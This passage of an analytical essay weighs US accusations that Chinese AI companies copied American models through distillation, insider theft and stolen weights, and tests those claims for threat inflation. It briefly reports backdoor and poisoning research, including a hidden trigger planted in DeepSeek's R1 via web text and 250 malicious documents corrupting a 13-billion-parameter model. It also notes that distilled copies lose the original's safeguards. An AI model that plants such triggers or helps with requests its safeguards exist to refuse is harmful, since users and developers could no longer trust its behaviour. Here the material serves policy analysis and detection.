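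On a charitable reading, "R1 and V3" means two families of models. DeepSeek kept the V3 name for later versions, including V3.2, whose 2025 paper appears in the *'DeepSeek' directory*, a reading list on the writer Gwern Branwen's website. V3.2 came out after all twelve American models, so DeepSeek could have used all of them for some model called R1 or V3. The agencies' mistake would then be ending the period a few months too early. Someone may have combined records from several periods under one heading.

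The critical reading starts from how the agencies describe DeepSeek's models. They say R1 was "released in early 2025" and quote the training cost of the original V3. Most readers will conclude that DeepSeek built the models that drew worldwide attention in January 2025 by distilling the models on the agencies' list, but at least nine of those were released too late for that to be possible. Three agencies signed the list even though anyone could have checked the dates, which gives readers some reason to doubt the details that outsiders can't check.

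The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away, so Moonshot would not have needed a false account to use it. The list also appears to count one Google image model twice, as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and under its nickname, Nano Banana.

The charitable reading is more likely, because the agencies had no reason to invent an accusation so easy to disprove. But the published passage is wrong about the period and does not show that distillation produced the original R1. The mistake also does not clear DeepSeek. GPT-4o was available months before R1, and Just Security reports that Microsoft's security researchers had already seen people allegedly connected with DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service in 2024.

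### The replies

Shortly after Anthropic's announcement in February, Latent Space, an AI newsletter, noted that none of the three companies had responded. Their silence is hard to interpret, because a guilty company would have good reason to say nothing, but so would an innocent one that saw no benefit in arguing with a foreign competitor. SCSP records that Alibaba denied a separate allegation about supplying AI chips.

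In September, China's government warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models, according to Martindale (2026) in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. Such a threat is not evidence for or against distillation.

Critics also call the American companies hypocritical for training their own models on other people's work. CyberScoop notes that artists, authors and news organisations are suing them over this. The criticism may affect how much sympathy the companies deserve, but it has no bearing on whether DeepSeek or MiniMax used the fraudulent accounts.

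### How much distillation helps

CNAS argues that the amounts are large enough to matter. It cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, of the Allen Institute for AI, that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported in February contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used only 6.4 billion tokens in the stage of training that taught R1 to imitate good answers. CNAS concludes that even if the three companies divided the tokens among themselves, the amount would exceed R1's dataset "by orders of magnitude".

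The three companies did not take equal shares. An equal third would be 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times R1's dataset, but DeepSeek had only about 150,000 exchanges, less than 1 per cent of the total. Lambert's range implies roughly 9,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, so DeepSeek's share would be about 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, which is less than R1's dataset. MiniMax's share would be more than 100 billion. The comparison therefore holds for MiniMax but not for DeepSeek, whose dataset CNAS uses. DeepSeek may have taken much more from OpenAI, or from Claude without Anthropic noticing.

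CNAS also reasons that if distillation did not pay off, it would be "a remarkable strategic error" for such capable companies to invest in it. This is a good reason to think that distillation helps, but not that it helps a lot, because it is cheap enough that even a small improvement would be worth the price. At an assumed average of $5 per million tokens, even 400 billion tokens would cost only $2 million, while CNAS puts the cost of a leading training run at hundreds of millions.

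People inside the Chinese industry provide some evidence too. Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, said that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts", and CNAS takes him to mean distillation. CNAS also says that a former engineer at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, appeared to confirm in an interview that distillation is widespread. These statements carry some weight because they reflect badly on the speakers' own industry, but neither speaker quantifies how much distillation helps.

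In limited measurements of publicly available distilled models, Epoch AI found a meaningful improvement on particular tests. To measure the effect of distillation on a leading Chinese model, someone would have to train it twice, with and without the distilled answers, and keep everything else the same. According to CNAS, analysts lack the company's model, its data, and the full set of distilled answers, and the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

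Comparing the finished models does not settle the matter. Chinese models come closer to American ones on tests of programming and science than on abstract puzzles. CNAS points out that this could be because programming and science are easier to distil, or because Chinese developers put their limited resources into the skills customers pay for.

The timing of China's progress does not clearly support the advisory either. SCSP uses an Epoch AI index that combines more than 50 tests. On that index, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then widened to about 9 by November 2025. The agencies date the campaigns from "at least late 2024". If distillation were the core of China's progress, one might expect the gap to have narrowed most after that date. But the campaigns could have started earlier, and American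 companies were also improving their models, so the gap might have been wider without distillation.

Even Wildeford and Bearman, who recommend sanctions against the companies in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, call the size of the effect "unclear and disputed". They explain that answers from another model can interact unpredictably with a developer's own training data, and that the resulting model does not always improve. Anthropic says that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on American models, a weaker claim than the agencies' "critical core".

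Toner told the Senate that there was strong evidence of Chinese distillation, but that distillation was unlikely to be "the sole—or even primary—factor" behind China's ability to follow American companies so closely. She thought several other factors, some legitimate and some not, were at least as important. Chinese scientists and engineers are innovative, and Chinese companies may also get American secrets through hacking and insiders. Just Security adds smuggled chips to these factors, citing a senior American official who said in February that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on them.

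Toner testified in April, before Anthropic accused Alibaba and the agencies published their advisory, so the agencies may have known things in September that she did not. But the public parts of those later accusations mostly add more exchanges, accounts and company names, and she had never doubted that the campaigns were large. She also warned that focusing too narrowly on distillation could draw attention and money away from other threats, including the theft of weights.

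## Which mechanisms fit the AI theft claims

A claim can be true and still come from people who would gain by exaggerating it. A mechanism of threat inflation fits a claim if the conditions for exaggeration exist, whether or not anyone has exaggerated. Weight theft, insider theft and distillation need separate answers because the evidence for each is so different. A jury convicted a Google engineer of stealing trade secrets, and several companies have recorded distillation on their own systems, but nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of a leading model's weights.

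| Mechanism | Copied weights | Insider theft | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case claims without evidence | Fits when speakers say that thefts have happened, because no case is public | Partly fits: one case went to trial, but claims of many more are guesses | Partly fits: companies counted the exchanges, but nobody has measured how much they helped |
| Choice of assessors | Partly fits: companies investigate their own breaches and may prefer to find none | Does not fit: a jury and a judge decided the main case | Fits: the companies that count the exchanges compete with the accused |
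| Selective release of secret evidence | Does not fit: nobody has released evidence of a theft | Does not fit: the defence could challenge the evidence in court | Partly fits: outsiders see totals and chosen examples, but nothing shows that anyone hid contrary evidence |
| Elite cueing | Partly fits: talk of stolen models suggests copied weights, though few leaders allege it | Partly fits: an FBI official said Ding stole for China's government, but the judge threw out the espionage convictions | Partly fits: leaders agree that it happens but not on how much it matters |
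| Interests | Partly fits: hawks and security firms gain from alarm, but a robbed company looks careless | Partly fits: prosecutors gain from a spy case, but the employer looks careless | Fits: the accusers gain protection from cheaper rivals |
| Biases | Partly fits: people who know the locks are weak may assume a burglary | Fits: some speakers treat one man's greed as a government plan | Partly fits: some speakers attribute companies' shortcuts to the state |

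### Planning for a theft and announcing one

A company deciding how well to guard its model weights should plan for a very capable thief, such as a foreign intelligence service, even if it has no sign that one has tried to steal them. Like a government preparing for an unlikely attack, it can adopt strong protections without claiming that a theft has happened.

An AI company may still buy too little security, because much of the harm from a theft would fall on the country rather than the company. Mahmood (2026) points this out in *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, a paper for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute. This is a good argument for the minimum security standards Mahmood recommends, and it would hold even if no thief had ever succeeded.

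Mahmood also goes much further, claiming that espionage campaigns against American AI companies are "no doubt underway" and that insiders reportedly believe foreign governments regularly steal leading models' weights. Mahmood cites interviews in which researchers repeated a joke that their company was China's leading AI laboratory, because spies could probably see everything it did. These researchers are good witnesses to weak security, but their joke is hardly evidence of theft, because they would probably tell it whether or not anyone had stolen the weights.

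Mahmood recommends that the National Security Agency (NSA) stage practice attacks on AI companies, which would produce better evidence. If friendly attackers copied a model's weights and nobody noticed, officials would know that a real theft could also have gone unnoticed, but not whether one had occurred.

The paper treats sabotage in much the same way. One researcher planted a hidden trigger in DeepSeek's R1 just by changing text on the open internet, and another study found that 250 malicious documents could corrupt a model with 13 billion parameters. Mahmood concludes that officials must assume Chinese operatives will try this on American models. That is a reasonable rule for planning, but Mahmood also says the evidence suggests "they will succeed", which goes well beyond what these experiments can support.

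### Kaufmann's tests on two statements

Mahmood's central claim is that Chinese developers are running a coordinated campaign to steal and sabotage American AI, with support from the Communist Party's security apparatus. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, was more cautious in a podcast from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*. Baker said that China has many talented researchers who would have very capable models even without distillation, but that distillation "certainly does give them a leg up". Kaufmann's four signs of threat inflation are implausible claims, a pattern of worst cases, a double standard of proof and circular reasoning.

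Baker's statement is well within the range that informed people consider plausible. It is consistent with Helen Toner's Senate testimony, and it includes a concession that OpenAI has no commercial reason to make. But a "leg up" could mean almost anything, so the statement would be hard to prove wrong.

Parts of Mahmood's account are less plausible. In September, the security agencies, which can read secret intelligence, claimed only that the Chinese government was likely aware of the distillation. They may have held something back, but "aware" is a much weaker claim than "support and contribution". Mahmood also writes that a jury convicted Linwei Ding of "collaborating with Chinese intelligence officers". Ding's espionage convictions still stood when the paper appeared in April, so it was fair to call him a spy. But the evidence prosecutors publicised was about a talent programme and two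 state-controlled organisations, not intelligence officers.

Mahmood also tends to assume the worst, choosing an alarming answer on how far the state directs the copying, how much Chinese models have gained from it, whether spies have already infiltrated American companies and whether sabotage would work. This pattern is weaker evidence of threat inflation than it might be, because Kaufmann applies the worst-case test only to unconnected questions, and a government bent on stealing AI might well do several of these things at once. Mahmood is more careful about whether China will nationalise its AI industry, treating it as one possibility.

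A double standard is harder to establish, since it requires two similar pieces of evidence that Mahmood treats differently. The closest example is the report that China made DeepSeek's researchers hand in their passports. Mahmood counts this as both a way of slowing American AI and a step towards nationalisation, but does not consider that China might be guarding its own secrets, as Mahmood wants American companies to do.

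The reasoning about China's progress is nearly circular. Mahmood starts from the premise that Chinese developers cannot train leading models on their own. The best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the best American ones since early 2025, and Mahmood takes this steady lag as a sign of copying, on the grounds that independent innovation would not produce it. The inferred copying is then used to confirm the premise. But a steady lag could also appear if Chinese developers were learning from published research, or improving at the same speed with fewer chips. Mahmood does offer some separate evidence for the premise, an estimate that all Chinese organisations together own a fifth as much AI computing power as Google.

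Mahmood ends by asking for a National Intelligence Estimate on Chinese AI to establish how far the state supports the theft, how much each kind of theft has helped, and what China's leaders intend. These are the right questions, but Mahmood already answers the first in the paper's introduction.

In the same interview, Tarun Chhabra, who holds the same post at Anthropic as Baker does at OpenAI, made a claim that falls between these two. He put the American lead at six to nine months and said that without distillation it would probably be closer to 18. On those figures, distillation has closed between half and two-thirds of the gap. Chhabra did not explain how Anthropic arrived at 18 months, and outside analysts lack the data to check it. Still, the figure is testable in principle, and he said that distillation alone cannot bring a developer level with the leaders.

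### Who can check a company's logs

In the Iraq debate, the government held nearly all the secret evidence. Much of the evidence on distillation is in Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's records of who opened each account and what they asked. These companies became the assessors because they own the records, not because anyone picked them for their pessimism, as the CIA did with Team B.

The government also has secret evidence. The White House's April memo said the government "has information indicating" industrial-scale campaigns, and China's embassy called the accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. Neither quotation includes evidence that a reader could check.

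Baker points out that each company can see only what happens on its own platform, so when rivals accuse the same developer, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with DeepSeek, their claims partly check each other. The September advisory may add less evidence than its three signatures suggest. If the agencies relied mainly on the companies' records, treating the advisory as independent confirmation would count the same evidence twice.

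An outside auditor could pick 400 accounts at random from the almost 25,000 that Anthropic linked to Alibaba and read their records. If 20 belonged to ordinary customers, the auditor could estimate that about 5 per cent of the total were misidentified, give or take two percentage points. The auditor would also have to examine how Anthropic linked the accounts to Alibaba, because counting the ordinary customers would not show who ran the others.

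The companies have legitimate reasons not to publish everything. Their logs contain customers' private questions, and a full description of how they catch distillers would help distillers avoid detection. Neither reason rules out a confidential audit or a closed session with a congressional committee.

In 2002 the missing evidence included dissents from the Air Force and the Energy Department. For the AI theft claims, it might include a batch of flagged accounts that proved innocent, or an experiment in which distillation hardly improved a model. American companies regularly distil their own models, so they are well placed to run such experiments. They could train a small model with and without a few billion words of a larger model's answers and publish the difference in performance. The result would not apply exactly to MiniMax or Moonshot, but it would be better than inferring the effect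 from the number of accounts.

### Mixed signals from Washington

Like the White House memo in April, the later accusations became exaggerated as they reached the public. The headline of Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) replaced the six companies named in the September advisory with "China." Hoefer (2026), in *28.8 Million Queries*, called the Alibaba campaign a "heist" in the subtitle, then explained that "nobody broke in" and that the aim was to harvest Claude's answers, not to take the model. Readers who stop at the subtitle may think that someone broke in and copied the model's weights.

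American leaders largely agree that Chinese companies distil American models. The White House repeated the accusation in July, when Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had targeted Anthropic's Fable model. Leaders agree much less about how serious distillation is. *The AI arms race's sneakiest tactic* (2026), a notice from Toner's centre at Georgetown, CSET, describes a debate in Washington over whether it is a major security threat or a "manageable technical issue".

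They also disagree about how far ahead the United States is. President Trump said "we're beating China by a lot", while Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that the lead was shrinking. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, put the lead at six to nine months. Stanford's annual AI report suggested that China had largely closed the gap in quality, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*.

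The government's decisions on chips don't match its warnings. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes national security experts' anger when the administration let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chips to China. The administration later allowed sales of the more powerful H200 under certain conditions. In 2026 the Commerce Department also put export controls on two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic responded by shutting off access to them for everyone. A voter who judged the danger by these actions might conclude that the government worried more about American models than about Chinese companies with American chips.

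These policies can be consistent. Sacks argues that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own, and someone can hold that view and still believe everything in the advisory. But the public hears several messages about how to respond to the copying and only one about whether it happens.

John Zaller's theory of how people follow leaders would predict that most Americans who hear the accusation accept it, since neither party has made a point of denying it, but divide over chip sales. The available polls on China cannot confirm this. Most Americans already had an unfavourable view of the country years before the White House memo. Those Americans are probably ready to believe that China steals AI, but the memo cannot have caused their unfavourable view. A pollster could test the effect of the wording by asking half a sample about "Chinese companies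 that used false accounts to train their models on Claude's answers" and the other half about "China stealing American AI".

### What each group gains

AI companies can use the accusation to argue for policies that help them. In the interview, Chhabra moved from distillation to chip export controls, saying, "You can steal the recipe, but you still need a kitchen." Such controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, whose low prices are a problem for American companies. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, from Z.ai, scored about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on an independent index and cost about a fifth as much to run.

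Companies and politicians also use competition with China to argue against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to stay ahead. In a speech in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the AI industry, and said that authoritarian governments had "stolen and used AI" to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance. Theft is a poor argument against regulation, because security rules would make theft harder.

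Some companies have wanted public money. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites a *New Yorker* report that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched a huge project to build human-level AI, and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

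The industry is divided, though. Nvidia, which sells chips and calls export controls "misguided", gains if people think the danger from China is small, while Anthropic gains if they think it is large.

Companies' interests also depend on the type of theft. A company that reports distillation accuses its customers of lying about who they are. Reporting stolen weights is riskier, because the company admits that it failed to protect its most valuable property, and customers might leave, investors might sell and Congress might impose security rules. Mahmood cites press reports that companies have discouraged security staff from telling policymakers about serious weaknesses, and that Leopold Aschenbrenner lost his job at OpenAI after raising such concerns. If these reports are right, the public record probably overstates the importance of distillation relative to stolen weights, because companies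 have reason to publicise distillation and hide the theft of weights.

Even distillation is somewhat embarrassing to report, because the company has to admit that thousands of false accounts got past its checks. It also has to admit that competitors can cheaply imitate part of an expensive model, which investors may not like to hear.

Security agencies gain work and influence from the theft claims. The September advisory recommends that companies share intelligence about distillation, and Mahmood wants the NSA to lead such an effort. The White House may have had another motive. Axios noted that the April memo came shortly before Trump's trip to Beijing, where he was expected to seek economic concessions. An accusation might have helped him bargain, but it might just as easily have harmed the talks, so the timing alone is weak evidence of that motive.

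Security firms profit from fear of theft, but some have made statements that make the threat sound smaller. Pukar Hamal, who runs the security company SecurityPal AI, told Axios that China lacked the chips and data to build a competitive leading model. Another firm, Aisle, advertised its own tools by saying they beat Anthropic's most feared model at finding software flaws, which made the model sound less extraordinary.

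When China seems frightening, people who study it gain readers, grants and sometimes government jobs. Critics of that fear can gain too, since articles that debunk a popular story also attract attention. The financial interests can be hard to separate. Transformer reports that a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, which has close links with Anthropic, paid for research centres that shaped President Biden's chip controls. Transformer also discloses that the foundation is its main funder. Aschenbrenner now runs an investment fund that holds shares in energy, chip and data centre companies, which would profit from a race with China, but he knew OpenAI's security from the inside and his description of it as lax could still be accurate.

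Bias can lead people to exaggerate even without a financial motive. Mahmood notes that about 38 per cent of top AI researchers at American companies took their first degree in China, and that Chinese law requires citizens to help the country's intelligence services. He concludes that they have "little choice but to comply". But a legal requirement doesn't show that thousands of people will obey it. If 5,000 such researchers worked in the United States and 25 of them passed secrets to China, companies would be right to look for the 25, but anyone who suspected a researcher merely because of a Chinese degree would be wrong 199 times out of 200.

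### The argument that the race is invented

Some scholars think Americans have exaggerated a broader threat than theft, that of China racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Ó hÉigeartaigh, at Cambridge University, argues in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* that American companies are racing to build AGI while China is pursuing long-term economic development. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives the underlying logic that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win.

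Transformer's article, by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, sets out the evidence. China's main AI plan focuses on using AI throughout the economy and does not mention AGI. Its latest five-year plan says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing has not pooled the country's computing power in one project, which a serious national attempt to build AGI would require. Chinese companies invest far less than American ones.

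Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) take up this argument in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quoting Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that "US-associated actors" constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. They write that some of these people probably believe the story, while others "may be deliberately inflating" the threat. They compare the technology industry's lobbying to the interest groups with privileged information and a stake in aggressive policies that Snyder describes in *Myths of Empire*. They also think the sales of H200 chips show that the US government has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race.

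They fear that the story could become self-fulfilling. China might start racing because it believes the United States is racing, and both countries would then have less time to make AI safe. They think this could lead to an American defeat, a war or the loss of human control over AI.

Their evidence comes mostly from what China says and does in public, as they acknowledge, and a government might leave secret ambitions out of a published plan. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. Chhabra also notes that China's Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, has held a session devoted to AI, which it had not always done for other technologies that China came to dominate. None of this establishes that China is racing, but it does make "fiction" too strong a word.

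China's aims do not determine whether its companies have copied American models. Alibaba could distil Claude to sell a cheaper programming tool, without any interest in superintelligence. A government could also be racing hard while relying entirely on its own scientists. Rendall and colleagues do not deny that theft takes place, and even mention other analysts' view that espionage could quickly wipe out any country's lead.

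The two claims are connected, however, when people judge how much a theft matters. If the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the world permanently, one stolen model could be a catastrophe. If AI is more like electricity, the same theft would do serious commercial harm and have some military consequences. Someone who exaggerates the stakes of the race can therefore exaggerate the importance of a real theft. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* accepts that the competition and its risks are real, but argues that a strategy based on an incomplete picture of China could do more harm than the threat itself.

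### The case that the danger is greater than it looks

Others think the public record understates the threat. Chhabra argues that what Chinese models can do matters as well as how far they trail American ones. If they stay exactly nine months behind, then once an American model can break into well-defended computer networks, a Chinese one will be able to do so nine months later, and many Chinese developers let anyone download their models. Baker adds that distillers copy a model's abilities without its safeguards, so the copies often help with requests that the original would refuse. Just Security argues that the government should act because the copied abilities could reach China's armed forces and intelligence services.

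These arguments are about the harm a copy could do, and they are strongest for dangerous skills such as hacking. They do not depend on how much of China's overall progress comes from distillation. A model that got only a tenth of its ability from Claude could still be dangerous if that tenth included writing computer viruses.

The companies have also counted only the campaigns they noticed. They could estimate how many they miss by comparing records. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic both search for the same resellers' networks. OpenAI finds 60, Anthropic finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists. Anthropic has found half of the networks OpenAI knows about, so it probably catches about half of them all. There would then be about 100 networks, of which the two companies together have found 80. The true total would be higher if both companies tend to catch the careless networks and miss the careful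 ones.

Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, told Axios it was "quite possible" that the Chinese had very good models they had not released, and that it would be arrogant for Americans to assume otherwise. This is a fair warning against complacency, but Stamos offered no evidence that such models exist. Past cases can't establish what a Chinese laboratory has today. Team B's similar suspicion about Soviet submarine detection proved wrong, but so did the CIA's belief that Soviet spies had learned nothing from the American atomic bomb project.

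### Where the Cold War comparison breaks down

The missile gap dispute ended because satellites photographed the places where missiles might be. Nothing comparable could settle a dispute about stolen model weights, because the copy may be on a few disks in an ordinary building.

This makes a lack of evidence much less informative than it was in 1961. Suppose that an analyst sees a 30 per cent chance that somebody has stolen a particular model's weights, and that the company would notice and report a theft only one time in five. If the company reports nothing, the chance falls to

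(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7),

or about 26 per cent. Years of silence from AI companies should therefore reassure people only slightly. It also means that people who believe in the thefts may never have to change their minds, however few cases come to light.

Rendall and colleagues point out that AI also "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often miss what they are meant to measure. In 1960 the Air Force and the Army disagreed about how many missiles the Soviet Union had, but they agreed on what to count, whereas an AI gap has no agreed unit. Abiri reports that the difference in performance between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months, while Chhabra and Sacks measure the lead in months. Both could be accurate, because a small difference in test scores may still take half a year to close.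 Speakers can therefore choose the percentage to alarm people or the months to reassure them.

Outsiders today are in one respect much better placed than they were during the Cold War, when no American could take apart a Soviet missile, because anyone can download many of the leading Chinese models and test them. Mahmood reports that DeepSeek's V3 often told users that it was ChatGPT. That suggests its training data contained many of ChatGPT's answers, though DeepSeek could have picked up some of them from public web pages, where people often post such answers.

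A company could set a better trap by slipping a few harmless inventions into its answers to a suspicious account, such as the birthplace of a poet who never existed, and later asking the suspect's new model about them. If a model not trained on those answers had a one in a hundred chance of getting each one right, its chance of getting three out of three would be one in a million, assuming that the guesses are independent and nobody has posted the answers online. Mahmood mentions speculation that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, already feeds false data to suspected distillers. A successful trap would show that the developer had trained on the answers, but not how much they had helped.

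Stolen weights would be easier to recognise if the thief released them. The owner could compare the two models' weights directly, and some resemblance would probably survive even if the thief had trained the copy further. If the thief kept the model private for an intelligence service to use, outsiders would have nothing to test.
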